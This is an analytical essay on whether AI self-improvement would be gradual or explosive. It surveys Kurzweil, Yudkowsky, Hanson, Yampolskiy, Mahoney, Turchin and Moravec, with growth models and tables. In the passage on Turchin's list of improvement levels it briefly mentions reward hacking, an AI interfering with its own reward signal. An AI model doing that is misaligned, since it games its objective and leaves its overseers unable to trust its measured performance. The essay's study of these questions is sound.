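The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known transhumanist to treat AI as a continuation of earlier progress. His law of accelerating returns holds that technological change speeds up exponentially, as biological evolution did before it, and that whenever one technology reaches its limits, another replaces it. Kurzweil expects a singularity by 2045, which would require machine intelligence to far exceed the total brainpower of humanity. He treats that threshold as a point on a smooth curve, so the process of improvement doesn't have to change to reach it.

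Yudkowsky thought that people were using the word "singularity" for several incompatible ideas. *Three Major Singularity Schools* (Yudkowsky, 2007) separates them into Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion, which the Alignment Forum entry on the singularity associates with Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively. The core claim of Accelerating Change is that technological change feeds on itself and therefore speeds up. Its stronger claim is that the change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so it can be forecast. Event Horizon writers hold that we can't predict a future shaped by minds smarter than ours, and Good expected a steep upturn once machines could design better machines. Yudkowsky considered both views hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's practice of extending today's curves past the arrival of such machines.

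Weak self-improvement can also produce exponential growth, so Kurzweil's curves can't show that the distinction is wrong. Yudkowsky wrote elsewhere that the singularity he worked on "has little to do with Moore's Law". It concerned the upper limit on intelligence, which he thought AI might break.

Anders Sandberg, a researcher long active among transhumanists, surveyed models of the singularity in 2010 and listed self-improving technology, in which better tools speed up the development of still better ones, separately from the intelligence explosion. The *FAI FAQ draft*, an introduction for newcomers, refers readers to Sandberg for the many meanings of "singularity" and explains only Yudkowsky's three. Sandberg also included economies, along with AIs and groups of emulated brains, among the things that might improve themselves recursively. After a workshop on intelligence explosions, he wrote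 that he was struck by how confident people were about the speed of such improvement, although some expected it to be fast and others slow.

Tyler rejected the idea of a line. In *The Singularity is Nonsense*, he argued that nobody will ever look back and name the date of the singularity, because there is no single human level for machines to cross. People's scores on intelligence tests vary widely, and machines overtake people in one field at a time. He preferred to call the process growth. The disagreement continued in July 2026, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced that the singularity was under way but described it as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point.

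### The reply from Loosemore and Goertzel

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel accepted much of the case for continuity. They allowed that one could treat the coming explosion as the third phase of a much larger one that has been happening for a long time, but they used the term "intelligence explosion" only for the third phase. That phase would begin with an AI that understands its own design at the level of a capable human researcher, or, as they put it, one that "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). An AI that could do any household job but not AI research would not be enough to start it.

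Loosemore and Goertzel wrote 1H for human-level intelligence and said that a climb to 1,000H would be an explosion of sorts even if it took a century. It would be new because people would have created minds that could create more powerful minds, whereas today they can only have children of 1H. Tyler could answer that people also create universities and companies. But people could copy an expert AI any number of times, as Loosemore and Goertzel noted, and a university cannot copy its professors.

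They drew the line there because they expected "just growth as usual" until such an AI arrives. Before then, the depth and speed of human thought would still limit the pace of growth. Whether human thought is the bottleneck does not depend on where one draws the boundary of the self. Vinding in effect denies that it is when discussing chips and energy.

Loosemore and Goertzel defended the claim by pointing out that companies complain that good researchers are scarce and expensive, but not that nature is too slow. It would be a strange coincidence, they argued, if science had reached the limits of its talent and its experiments at the same time. I don't find this convincing, because a sensible laboratory brings the two limits together on purpose. It hires researchers until another one would add less than the same money spent on equipment, and buys equipment on the same principle. A shortage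 of researchers therefore doesn't show that everything else could keep up if there were many more of them.

Other writers put the line elsewhere. Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, placed it at the point where an AI becomes better at AI design than the team that built it. *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, explains his "crossover" as the point where much of the work of improving an AI comes from the AI itself. These events need not coincide. Thousands of copies of an AI that is a mediocre researcher might do most of the work years before any AI could outdo its makers. The choice of line will hardly matter if the takeoff is fast, because the gap between the two events will be short. A long gap would make Tyler's gradual account look more accurate.

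### Facts and boundaries

In a 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, Hanson wrote that one can describe any new thing as unprecedented or as another example of something familiar, so the question is which description is more useful. Yudkowsky replied that a description too coarse to show the new feedback loop was no basis for a forecast. He compared forecasting from such a description to predicting how a bird would fly outside the atmosphere from how it flies inside it.

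Part of the dispute is only about how to define the "self" that improves. If the definition is wide enough, every improvement is self-improvement. An AI that redesigned itself in a week would then be one more case of civilisation improving itself, and the word "strong" would no longer distinguish it from ordinary technological progress. But a narrower definition has to be applied consistently. If an AI's chips count as part of the AI, it is hard to see why a scientist's computer should not count as part of the scientist.

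The rest of the dispute is about what would happen, in particular whether a gradual handover from people to machines would produce a gradual acceleration. Tyler assumed it would. Suppose, though, that machines do the thinking in research 1,000 times as fast as people and take over a growing share of it. The table shows how much faster research as a whole would go if every step had to wait for the one before. In the middle column, only thinking takes time. In the last column, factories and experiments took up a tenth of the original time and don't get any faster.

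| Share of the thinking that machines do | Speed-up if only thinking takes time | Speed-up if factories and experiments take a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.2 times |
| 99% | 91 times | 9.1 times |
| 100% | 1,000 times | 9.9 times |

If thinking is the only bottleneck, removing people from the last 1 per cent of the work makes research about eleven times faster, even if the handover up to that point was gradual. Salamon's threshold would then be close to a real event. With even a modest second bottleneck, the same step speeds up research by less than a tenth, which hardly anyone would notice. Both columns describe the same civilisation with the same boundary, so Tyler can be right about what the self includes and still be wrong about whether its progress will suddenly accelerate.

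## Weak and strong self-improvement in software

A program has clearer boundaries than a civilisation. The program's source code is a definite text, so programmers can compare versions and measure whether the new one works better. Yampolskiy classified self-improving software by how deeply a program changes itself and what it gains.

### Three levels of change

The lowest of his three levels is self-modification, which doesn't improve performance. For example, some computer viruses rewrite their code each time they copy themselves, so that antivirus software searching for a known series of instructions won't find it. The new copy does the same thing as the old one.

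Weak self-improvement is the middle level, and Yampolskiy's main example is the genetic algorithm. An engineer who wants good settings for a machine can have a program generate a few hundred sets at random and score each one. The program discards the worst, mixes and slightly alters the best, and scores the results again. After many generations, the settings may be far better than any the engineer would have found. But the easy gains come early, and the program scores, mixes and alters the settings the same way in the last generation as in the first.

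The top level is recursive improvement, in which a program replaces its whole algorithm with a different approach, and does so more than once. Each new version must also be better than the original at improving later versions. A genetic algorithm might reach this level by replacing random changes with a method that identifies why certain settings fail, and later replacing that method too.

Yampolskiy also wrote that a true RSI system is supposed to escape diminishing returns, with improvements that become more substantial over time. This condition is much stricter than his description of the top level, and it makes a prediction about RSI systems part of their definition. A program could replace its algorithm five times, each time with a better improver, and fit his description of the top level even if each replacement brought a smaller gain than the one before.

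In 2015 Yampolskiy called recursive self-improvement "a purely theoretical concept" with no working examples. Yet in the conference version of his paper, he credits the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first concrete algorithms for it. Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis applied genetic programming, which evolves whole programs, to itself to evolve better methods of genetic programming. In 2001 a neural network built by his former student Sepp Hochreiter learned an excellent learning algorithm, at least for quadratic functions. Yampolskiy's two statements are compatible if "working" means able to keep improving across many kinds of problem. But he also puts "learning to learn" at the middle level, which is hard to reconcile with counting Hochreiter's network as recursive self-improvement.

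Yampolskiy described two ways a program might find its next version. One is to go through every possible piece of code up to some length and pick one it can prove is better. This is guaranteed to work if a better program of that length exists, but there are about 10³⁰¹ strings of just 1,000 bits, so nobody could finish the search. The other is for the program to design and test its replacement as an engineer would. Yampolskiy considered the fundamental open problem to be whether any system can do this deliberately.

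### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. An optimising compiler looks for translations that run faster, and since it is itself a program, it can compile its own source code. In an illustration that Yampolskiy took from the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, the first pass might make the compiler 20 per cent more efficient and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more there would be no further gain. Two passes would make the compiler 1.2 × 1.03, or about 1.24, times as efficient as it was at the start, and later passes would add little.

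Even the 3 per cent needs explaining, because a faster compiler normally chooses the same translations as a slower one. Compiling itself should therefore speed it up once, and after that it should reproduce itself exactly. The developers of GCC, a widely used collection of compilers, use this to check their builds. They build the compiler in stages, using each stage to compile the next, and compare the second stage with the third. According to *Makefile Targets*, a page of the GCC manual, the two should match if the compiler is running properly, so a difference suggests a fault rather than further improvement.

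A second gain is possible if the compiler works to a time limit. Once it runs 20 per cent faster, it can try more rearrangements of the code in the time allowed, and it may find a few good ones that it missed before. But it still searches the same kinds of rearrangement, and eventually none of those left is worth making. To improve further, it would have to invent a new kind of optimisation, as its programmers do, and none of its code does that.

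In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky compared the self-optimising compiler to someone who buys a single bond. An investor who starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5 per cent and reinvests four-fifths of the interest earns 4 per cent more each year, and has about $219,000 after 20 years. The compiler's gains don't compound in this way, because its extra speed doesn't help it find new optimisations.

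The program that Hal Finney described on the Extropians list used its improvements to make further improvements. Its author, Mike Perry, started with two identical copies. One altered the other and tested it on problems such as finding a short route through many cities. The improved copy then replaced the one doing the altering, so each round began with a better improver. According to the entry on LessWrong, once an agent can improve its ability to improve itself, "each step will yield exponentially more improvements". Perry's program is a counterexample, since it soon ran out of improvements even though its improver had become better.

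### Buying memory and inventing it

Yampolskiy did not count buying more memory as recursive improvement because he saw it as linear scaling. Twice as much memory holds twice as much data, and the tenth purchase takes no more skill than the first. Suppose a program tests possible rewrites of itself, and the number it can test each day is proportional to its memory. If each successful rewrite takes ten times as many tests to find as the last, the program needs ten times as much memory at every step to keep up the same pace. The added memory doesn't make it any better at choosing which rewrites to test.

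Inventing a faster kind of memory takes design ability, and the new memory may then help the program with its next design, while the buyer has to wait for someone else to invent the next kind. But the invention is a sign of strong self-improvement only if the program becomes better at inventing. A program that invents one faster memory and never invents another has done no more than the compiler did. The memory example also fits badly with Yampolskiy's own remark that better hardware mostly speeds a system up, while getting better at improving requires new algorithms, because faster memory is hardware.

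Buying may still be the better choice for a young AI, for reasons beyond the economic ones Hall gives. In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin (2018) guesses that an AI might gain a factor of 100 to 1,000 by running on more computers. He expects at most a factor of five from faster processors in the early stages, because human designers have already increased processor speeds about as far as is economical.

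### Direct and indirect improvement

Yampolskiy's top level includes both direct RSI and indirect RSI, in which a program has help from people or other systems. Mixed teams of people and programs had already done well at chess and at proving theorems, so he thought it would be surprising if they had no advantage in designing AI.

His doubt about computer scientists, that they "remain unenhanced" while their programs improve, makes sense if the self is the scientists alone. They are then a protected level, like the brain in Yudkowsky's account of science. If the self is the scientists and their software together, part of it has improved, and the better software helps the scientists write the next version. Yampolskiy did not require every part of a program to change either, and he left open whether an RSI system would have to keep some code fixed, such as its goals or the module that checks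 new versions. An unchanged part matters more when it also has to come up with the ideas, as the scientists do.

Turchin applies the same reasoning to companies. His main example of a "self-improving organization" is Google, which by 2018 had neural networks that designed other neural networks, and special chips to run them. People still did many of the steps, so the speed of human thought limited the whole cycle.

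Whether RSI is direct or indirect depends partly on how one counts systems. Perry's two copies were improving each other, which is indirect RSI if they count as two systems and direct RSI if they count as one, even though the code and results are the same either way.

### Mahoney's improving sequence

In *Is there a model for RSI?*, the programmer Matt Mahoney (2008) asked the SL4 mailing list for a mathematical model of recursive self-improvement (RSI). He wanted a simulated world in which agents made themselves more intelligent without any outside test or scoring function, a condition that excluded genetic algorithms. A few months later he posted his own definition, and Yampolskiy presents a later version of it.

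In this definition, a goal is a function *G* that gives a numerical score to every possible output. *P*(*t*) is the output of program *P* when it has *t* steps in which to run, and counts as 0 if the program has not finished by then. The rest of the definition builds on these two ideas:

- *P* has goal *G* if, beyond some point, extra time never lowers its score and there is always a longer time that would raise it.
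- *Q* improves on *P* if both have goal *G*, *Q* scores higher at some time limit, and *P* does not overtake it at any longer one.
- An improving sequence is an endless series of programs *P*₁, *P*₂, *P*₃ and so on, in which each improves on the one before.
- *P*₁ is an RSI program if every program in the series prints the code of the next when given the special input −1.

A very simple program can satisfy all of this. Suppose the score is the size of the number printed. The first program prints its time limit, the second prints twice its limit, the third three times, and so on. On input −1, each prints a copy of itself with the multiplier raised by one. Ignoring time limits too short for the programs to finish, the scores rise forever, but the hundredth program is no better at writing successors than the first. Mahoney's definition requires programs to get better at their goal but not at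 improving themselves, so it includes programs whose self-improvement is only weak.

Mahoney called his own example program "rather trivial". Denis (2008), in *A model of RSI*, objected that there is no substantial difference between a program and its data, so "rewriting itself" is an illusion. Mahoney agreed that his definitions could not distinguish RSI from a simple program with a goal. He suggested instead that RSI must use no outside information beyond what was available at the start. He listed books on how to write books and computers that help to design faster computers as things that might count, and machine learning, education and the development of culture as things that did not. The list doesn't really follow his rule, because people who write books about writing learn from other people's books, and chip designers learn from experiments.

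#### The logarithmic bound

Mahoney also proved that the algorithmic complexity of the *n*th program grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*. Algorithmic complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. Anyone who has *P*₁ and *n* can recover *P*ₙ by running the chain of programs *n* − 1 times. *P*₁ has a fixed length, and writing *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits. After a million rounds, the latest program can therefore contain only about 20 more bits of information than the first, plus a small overhead.

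Yampolskiy concluded that RSI programs could gain very little knowledge in practice. This is right about arbitrary facts, since a program cut off from the world can't work out a city's street plan from its own code. But the limit doesn't apply to a program that can read, run experiments or collect data. Complexity is also a poor measure of ability.

Yudkowsky made this last point in *Complexity and Intelligence*. He imagined a short program that runs an artificial evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints the winner. The winner is hardly more complex than the program, because the program already specifies the whole contest, but the winner may be able to do far more. By contrast, "swallowing a bucket of random bits" would make a mind much more complex without teaching it any mathematics.

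The bound also doesn't account for computing time. A short program could in principle find the best move in every chess position by following every possible game to its end, though no real computer could finish. A complete table of those moves would have low complexity because the short program could generate it, but a player with the table could answer at once. A comment in *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* applies this to self-improvement. A machine might be able to simulate any successor it could build, but the successor might run much faster than the simulation.

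Complexity does set one limit, because no program can determine, for every program much longer than itself, whether that program will ever stop (the halting problem). Yudkowsky accepted this but thought real programs would fail long before they reached that limit. He also argued that observing the outside world would not help much, since a program can't recognise the correct answer about whether another program will stop just by seeing it.

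### Can a program make a more capable one?

In the June 2008 post, Mahoney listed a shorter objection, that any agent able to build a smarter one, or to reliably test whether another is smarter, must already be as smart as that other agent. Yampolskiy turned this into a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program *R* can't solve a problem *X*, but rewrites itself and then solves *X*. *R* did the rewriting, so the rewriting counts as part of how *R* solved *X*. *R* could therefore solve *X*, which contradicts the assumption. So *R* can never rewrite itself into a program that solves *X*.

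The proof depends on an ambiguity in what *R* "can" do. Imagine that *R*, as written, would need 100 years to solve *X*, but can spend a month writing a program *S* that solves *X* in a day. If "can" refers to what a program's present code can do within a year, *S* can solve *X* and *R* can't, which is not a contradiction because they are different programs. If "can" also covers what a program's successors do, *R* could solve *X* in a month and a day all along, and the assumption that it couldn't was false. The proof then shows only that *R* can't do anything that neither it nor any of its successors can do, which doesn't rule out self-improvement. *S* is still the more capable program, since it will solve the next problem of the same kind in a day, while an unmodified *R* would need another 100 years.

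The proof therefore confuses the program with its successor, partly because it uses a single symbol for both. Elsewhere in the same paper, Yampolskiy describes self-improvement as an attempt to create "a different system" that is better at the same goals. Turchin gives a practical reason to think of it that way. A program that overwrites the instructions it is running may crash, so it would do better to edit a copy and then switch to it.

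Yudkowsky dismissed the idea that a builder must be as smart as what it builds, calling it the "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist" sophistry. Mahoney's own list of arguments for recursive self-improvement includes a similar case. He estimates that evolution used only about 10 million bits of genetic information to produce brains that can learn a billion bits.

Mahoney's word "test" raises a more serious problem. A program has to recognise a better successor, and Yampolskiy pointed out that nobody knows how to test intelligence far above the human level. It isn't clear how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. He also cited Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program has a property such as being very intelligent. But a self-improving program would mostly test programs it had designed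 itself, and checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, a computer can multiply two large primes in a moment but may need years to recover them from the product.

Testing can still take a lot of computing time. Turchin reports a chess programmer's advice that it takes more than 10,000 games, or about a day on a home computer, to confirm that a new version is 1 per cent better. His example is a score of 5,050 to 4,950. But if the two programs were equally good and no games were drawn, the new version would still lead by at least that much about one time in six. A lead of the same proportion would need nearly 40,000 games to meet the usual standard of statistical significance. The number of games needed is inversely proportional to the square of the improvement, so a gain half as large needs four times as many. Self-improvement might therefore slow down because of the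 time needed for testing, even if the program kept generating good ideas.

### Large gains without recursion

Weak self-improvement can produce large gains. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, played board games against itself for several hours and became better than the best human players, while its learning algorithm stayed the same.

Turchin argues more broadly that many modest gains could multiply. He divides an AI into levels such as hardware, learning and code, with about 30 sublevels in all. He assumes that recursion contributes nothing and that returns diminish so quickly at each sublevel that an AI can only double its performance there. If the gains are independent and multiply, overall performance improves by a factor of 2³⁰, or a little over a billion. Turchin concludes that an AI starting at the human level would equal a billion people, which he regards as a mild form of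 superintelligence.

The total depends heavily on these assumptions. The table shows how it changes with smaller gains, fewer independent levels, or gains that add instead of multiplying.

| Gain at each level | Independent levels | Total if gains multiply | Total if gains add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 6 times | 3 times |
| 20% | 30 | 237 times | 7 times |
| 100% | 10 | 1,024 times | 11 times |
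| 100% | 30 | 1.07 billion times | 31 times |

Turchin's evidence for multiplication comes from computer chess. Adding processors and making them faster each bring rapidly diminishing returns, but their effects multiply. This is good evidence for two kinds of hardware improvement, but little evidence that better hardware, more data and better code would all multiply in the same way. Some entries on his list are also doubtful. One is reward hacking, in which an AI interferes with its own reward signal, and which Turchin himself calls maladaptive. Others, such as learning about self-improvement, are recursive, although the estimate is supposed to exclude recursion.

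A billionfold increase in computing also differs from a billionfold increase in ability. Turchin notes that a chess program's rating almost stops rising after a certain number of processors. He replies that an AI may need only enough intelligence to win at a given task, after which further gains hardly matter. This reply is sensible for chess, but it gives no reason to equate the AI with a billion people. Turchin's argument still shows that many weak improvements could add up to a very large one, even if the figure of a billion is little more than a guess.

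### The middle level renamed

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) attribute to Yampolskiy the labels "Weak RSI" for his middle level and "Strong RSI" for his top level. In his own papers, Yampolskiy calls the middle level weak self-improvement and only the top level recursive. Their example of the middle level is neural architecture search, in which a program tries many designs for a neural network and keeps the best.

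The new label also conflicts with their own definition of RSI, which requires a system to improve its capacity to improve itself. A fixed search procedure that finds better networks doesn't do that. The difference matters because they place nearly all current language models and agents at the middle level, and write that no deployed system has convincingly reached the top one. Almost no current AI is therefore recursively self-improving under Yampolskiy's labels, while almost all of it is under theirs, even though the systems and the evidence are the same.

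## How strongly each gain must feed back into the next

A program can get better at improving itself and still progress hardly any faster if only a small part of each gain goes into producing the next. Yudkowsky tried to define the difference between weak and strong self-improvement in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a 5 December 2008 post, after Hanson and several readers questioned what he meant by "recursion".

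### The saver and the bond

Yudkowsky imagines a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. The friend then buys a ten-year bond for $10,000, which pays $500 a year, and spends the interest as well. After *t* years he has earned 100,500*t* dollars instead of 100,000*t*. His past earnings have raised the rate at which he earns, so he thinks he has discovered recursion. But his total still grows linearly, only slightly faster, and nothing he earns later will raise the rate again. The self-optimising compiler has the same problem.

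The friend then offers to buy a $100 bond every year. At 5 per cent interest, each bond adds $5 to his annual income, so his income keeps rising. Yudkowsky still doesn't count this as strong feedback. To explain why, he supposes that $10,000 falls out of the sky. The friend buys his usual $100 bond, spends the rest, and earns no more in later years than he would have without the windfall. If he instead invested half of any money he found, he would buy $5,000 worth of bonds and earn an extra $250 a year.

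Next, the friend suggests investing 0.1 per cent of everything he earns, including the interest. In the first year this also comes to $100, so his accounts would look the same as under the previous plan, but a windfall of $10,000 would now lead him to invest an extra $10. Yudkowsky accepts this as a sustained feedback loop, but an extremely weak one. The friend's income would grow by 0.005 per cent a year and take nearly 14,000 years to double.

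For a strong loop, Yudkowsky has the friend start with $100,000 in bonds at 5 per cent and reinvest 80 per cent of the interest. If *y* is the value of the bonds, it grows at the rate

*dy*/*dt* = 0.8 × 0.05 × *y* = 0.04*y*

The solution is *y* = 100,000*e*⁰·⁰⁴ᵗ, where *e* is about 2.718. The value doubles in (ln 2)/0.04, or about 17.3, years. If the friend reinvests once a year instead of continuously, doubling takes about 17.7 years. If he reinvests continuously but only 40 per cent of the interest, it takes about 43 years. The growth is exponential in every case, and there is no particular percentage at which the loop becomes strong.

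Yudkowsky also offers a general rule for adding recursion to a process. If a quantity grows as *y* = *F*(*t*), the rule replaces this with *dy*/*dt* = *F*(*y*), so that growth depends on the amount already reached instead of the date. A straight line, *y* = *At*, becomes *dy*/*dt* = *Ay*, which is exponential. The rule gives the shape of the new curve but not its speed. Applied literally to the friend's earnings of 100,000*t*, it would give a growth rate of 100,000 per year instead of 0.04. Yudkowsky left the constants open, but they determine whether the feedback is strong or weak.

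### Different computers for Intel's engineers

Yudkowsky used the same kind of windfall to answer Tyler, who held that Moore's law was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. He asked how much the next generation of chips would slow down if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, ten years out of date. He also asked how much it would speed up if they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could use the extra speed but learn nothing from the design. This thought experiment tests the strength of the feedback because it changes the engineers' computers but not what the engineers know.

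Yudkowsky guessed that not much would happen. If chips normally doubled in power every 18 months, doubling might take 19 months with the old computers and 17 with the new ones. As far as he knew, computing power did not limit Intel's research, and he supposed that the company spent far more on salaries and factories than on computers. He had never worked there, and he invited anyone who had to correct him.

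His guesses imply a very weak feedback loop. At 18 months per doubling, computers become about 100 times as powerful in ten years. By his guesses, engineers with computers 100 times as powerful would produce the next generation only about 6 per cent faster. If progress were instead proportional to the power of the engineers' computers, the same improvement would cut the doubling time from 18 months to about five days.

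The test can reveal things that a record of past progress can't. For example, the friend's accounts for one year don't show whether he invests a fixed $100 or a share of his income. It is feasible to run the test by taking some computers away, though not by borrowing them from the future. An AI laboratory could likewise take away some of its researchers' AI tools.

Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that the speed of individual processors had stopped following its old trend in 2004, while the number of transistors per square centimetre had stayed on track. Transistors could therefore keep shrinking without single processors speeding up at the old rate. This was something like an accidental, partial test of Yudkowsky's guess, but it gives his guess only weak support, since engineers could still get more computing power by using many processors at once.

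### Tyler and the former Intel engineer

In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Tyler agreed that new computers would have only a small direct effect inside Intel, but he thought Yudkowsky had calculated the wrong thing, because Intel's chips also help people elsewhere write software, publish information and design other computer parts that Intel's engineers later use. He called the chips "just one organ" in the self-improving ecosystem of human civilisation.

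A better test of Tyler's view would be to give everyone computers from 2018, then wait for the improved tools to reach Intel. The effect would probably be larger than a month, but neither Tyler nor Yudkowsky estimated it. Tyler also argued that we wouldn't see steady technological progress unless we were part of a self-improving system. That doesn't follow, since weak self-improvement can produce steady progress too.

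Others had made Tyler's main point long before. In November 1996 William Kitchen told the Extropians list that chip designers already relied on circuit simulators, automatic layout programs and heat analysis software, all of which ran better on each new generation of computers. He expected intelligent machines to continue this pattern, perhaps with a shorter doubling time but still a constant one. Two years later Damien Sullivan described the same loop and asked why the next step should be explosive instead of merely exponential.

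A former Intel employee named Jed also replied to Yudkowsky's invitation. He had spent two years in process engineering, where he ran the AI laboratory. He disagreed with Yudkowsky and thought more computing power probably speeds up progress almost in proportion. The speed of a chip depends on its slowest signal paths, and engineers find these by simulating the physics of the circuit. A more accurate simulation lets them leave smaller safety margins, and accuracy usually depends on how much computing power they have.

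Yudkowsky had suggested that engineers stuck with 1998 hardware could link more machines together. Jed replied that Intel generally couldn't use more processors in place of faster ones. Software that runs well on many processors is hard to write and even harder to change, and few people could do it.

When Yudkowsky asked for a rough figure, Jed guessed that design cycles would run hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years in the future. This is consistent with the 17-month estimate because designing a chip's circuits is separate from developing the manufacturing process, which determines how small the transistors can be. Process development involves many physical experiments that a faster computer wouldn't shorten, so Jed conservatively assumed that it wouldn't speed up at all. Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, which depends on the process, so new computers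 could make design hundreds of times faster while leaving Moore's law almost unchanged.

Jed thought Intel would use the extra power to try stranger designs, such as chips that work without a common clock or that compute with probabilities. Just turning out similar designs more often would make little economic sense. With much less power than it had, the company would have to stick to cautious designs and release new ones more slowly.

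Jed also said that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips had become hundreds of times more complex. The engineers had needed better computers just to keep up. If so, progress could depend on the feedback loop without accelerating because of it, and the two halves of the test could have very different results. Taking away ten years of progress might leave the engineers unable to simulate their current chips, whereas adding ten years might help only until the factories became the bottleneck.

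Yudkowsky thanked Jed and said he had not known that Intel depended so heavily on physics simulations. In 2013 he wrote that engineers could no longer design the largest processors, with over two billion transistors, without help from computers. He thus conceded that computers were necessary, but not that better ones would make much difference.

### Researchers who run on their own chips

As an example of strong feedback, Yudkowsky imagined that Intel's engineers were uploads (human minds running as software) on the chips their own factories produced. The rest of humanity would run on the same chips, and robots and sensors would speed up at the same rate. He stressed that this was unrealistic, and he didn't find it very interesting because the minds would become faster but no smarter. But speed is much simpler to model than intelligence.

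Let *s* be the speed of computers compared with their speed at the start. In the ordinary world, Moore's law gives *s* = *e*ᵗ, with time measured in units of about 26 months if speed doubles every 18. Yudkowsky assumes that progress depends on how much time the researchers have spent working, not on the calendar. Call this subjective time *y*. As long as people think at a constant speed, *y* and *t* rise together, so the historical record fits either assumption. Once the researchers run on the chips, they do *s* years of work in each calendar year, so *dy*/*dt* = *s*. Speed is now *s* = *e*ʸ, and therefore

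*dy*/*dt* = *e*ʸ

Multiplying both sides by *e*⁻ʸ and integrating gives −*e*⁻ʸ = *t* − *C*, where *C* is a constant that depends on the starting point. Rearranging gives

*y* = −ln(*C* − *t*)

The speed, *e*ʸ, is then 1/(*C* − *t*). As *t* approaches *C*, the denominator shrinks to zero, and both the speed and the amount of work done become infinite.

How soon this happens depends on when the researchers move to better chips. Suppose each doubling takes 18 months of their own time, and they upgrade only after each doubling is complete. The first doubling takes 18 calendar months, the second 9 and the third 4.5. The series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … adds up to 36 months, the figure Yudkowsky gave in 2013. His equation, however, describes researchers who upgrade continuously and so benefit from each small gain immediately. With *y* = 0 at the start, *C* is exactly one unit of time, or 18/(ln 2) ≈ 26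 months. The table compares the two cases with ordinary human research.

| Chip speed | Months with human engineers | Months if uploads upgrade at each doubling | Months if uploads upgrade continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 18 | 18 | 12.98 |
| 4 times | 36 | 27 | 19.48 |
| 8 times | 54 | 31.5 | 22.72 |
| 16 times | 72 | 33.75 | 24.35 |
| 1,024 times | 180 | 35.96 | 25.94 |
| Infinite | Never | 36 | 25.97 |

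This loop passes the counterfactual test easily. Yudkowsky imagined giving the uploads chips from six doublings ahead, without the knowledge of how to make them. They would immediately work 64 times as fast, though they might notice only that the planets seemed to move more slowly. They could then do the nine years of research needed to make such chips themselves in about seven weeks.

The uploads would also get past an obstacle to research more quickly. Yudkowsky imagined that, with human engineers, chips would stop improving for ten years after 2020. If the uploads had started in late 2008, they would reach the same obstacle after about 12 years of their own time, when they were running 256 times as fast as at the start. At that speed, ten years of stagnation would take about two weeks of calendar time.

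The infinity can't happen, because no physical machine can do infinitely many calculations in a finite time. Signals can't travel faster than light, and calculations give off heat. These limits are very high, though. Yudkowsky estimated in 2013 that signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and that the brain gives off about a million times as much heat per operation as the theoretical minimum. He concluded that thinking could run at least a million times as fast as it does in the brain.

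A millionfold increase is about 20 doublings. If the uploads upgraded at each doubling, the twentieth would have to take about 90 seconds from start to finish, including building the factory and making the chips. The assumption about fast robots would therefore fail long before the chips reached their physical limits. If manufacturing always took at least a month, however fast the researchers thought, the chips could double in speed at most once a month. That growth would still be extraordinarily fast, but it would be exponential and never become infinite.

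### Earlier versions of the argument

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had described a similar loop in 1985. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, he assumed that the growth rate of computing power per dollar was proportional to the number of computer scientists, which he put at 10,000. Artificial computer scientists would then raise that growth rate as they became cheaper. In his model, growth becomes infinite about 11 years after there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones.

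Yudkowsky proposed a shorter version on the Extropians list in 1996, under the name "recursive Moore's Law". Hanson replied that computing power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a better argument for a constant doubling time in subjective years.

In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) compared a later version with the historical record. He doubted that doubling the number of people in computer research would double the rate of progress, or that a large team could have done much to improve computers around 1700. These are good objections to treating total brainpower as the driver of progress, but they apply less well to uploads. In 2008 Yudkowsky pointed out that 10,000 researchers can't do in one year what 100 can do in 100 years. A group that thinks 100 times as fast might, since each researcher can still build on the results of the last experiment, if the experiments speed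 up too.

In September 1998 Yudkowsky said he had meant the scenario only to illustrate positive feedback and didn't consider it plausible. He still thought it useful as a minimum case, because it left out improvements in the quality of thought. Hanson replied that it might be far too optimistic in other ways, so Yudkowsky would have to defend it before using it as a lower bound. When Hanson pressed him for technical analysis, Yudkowsky refused to put his rough models in "impressive mathematical uniforms they are not entitled to wear". The 2008 equations describe much the same scenario, though Yudkowsky again warned readers not to take it as a forecast.

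The roboticist Hans Moravec had already published the equation in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He used *W* for the world's knowledge and *V* for computer speed, and assumed that *V* = *e*ᵂ. If computers alone produce knowledge, then *dW*/*dt* = *V*, which is Yudkowsky's equation with different letters. Moravec thought it more realistic to assume that people keep working at a steady pace alongside the computers, which gives *dW*/*dt* = 1 + *V*. Knowledge then grows almost linearly for a long time, curves upward as the computers overtake the people, and still becomes infinite in a finite time.

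Moravec called the assumption that *V* = *e*ᵂ "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. He tried weaker relationships, and several still produced the infinity. But if speed was only proportional to knowledge, growth was exponential.

### Hanson's objection to the word "recursive"

Hanson complained, in comments reprinted in his joint volume with Yudkowsky, that "recursive" could mean two things. It could mean that growth accelerates, in which case one would have to show that faster researchers produce accelerating growth before calling them recursive. Or it could mean a loop in which each factor helps the next one grow, whether or not growth accelerates. Hanson had thought Yudkowsky meant a loop. He also called Yudkowsky's model "extremely stark" because it left out things that even simple models of economic growth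 include.

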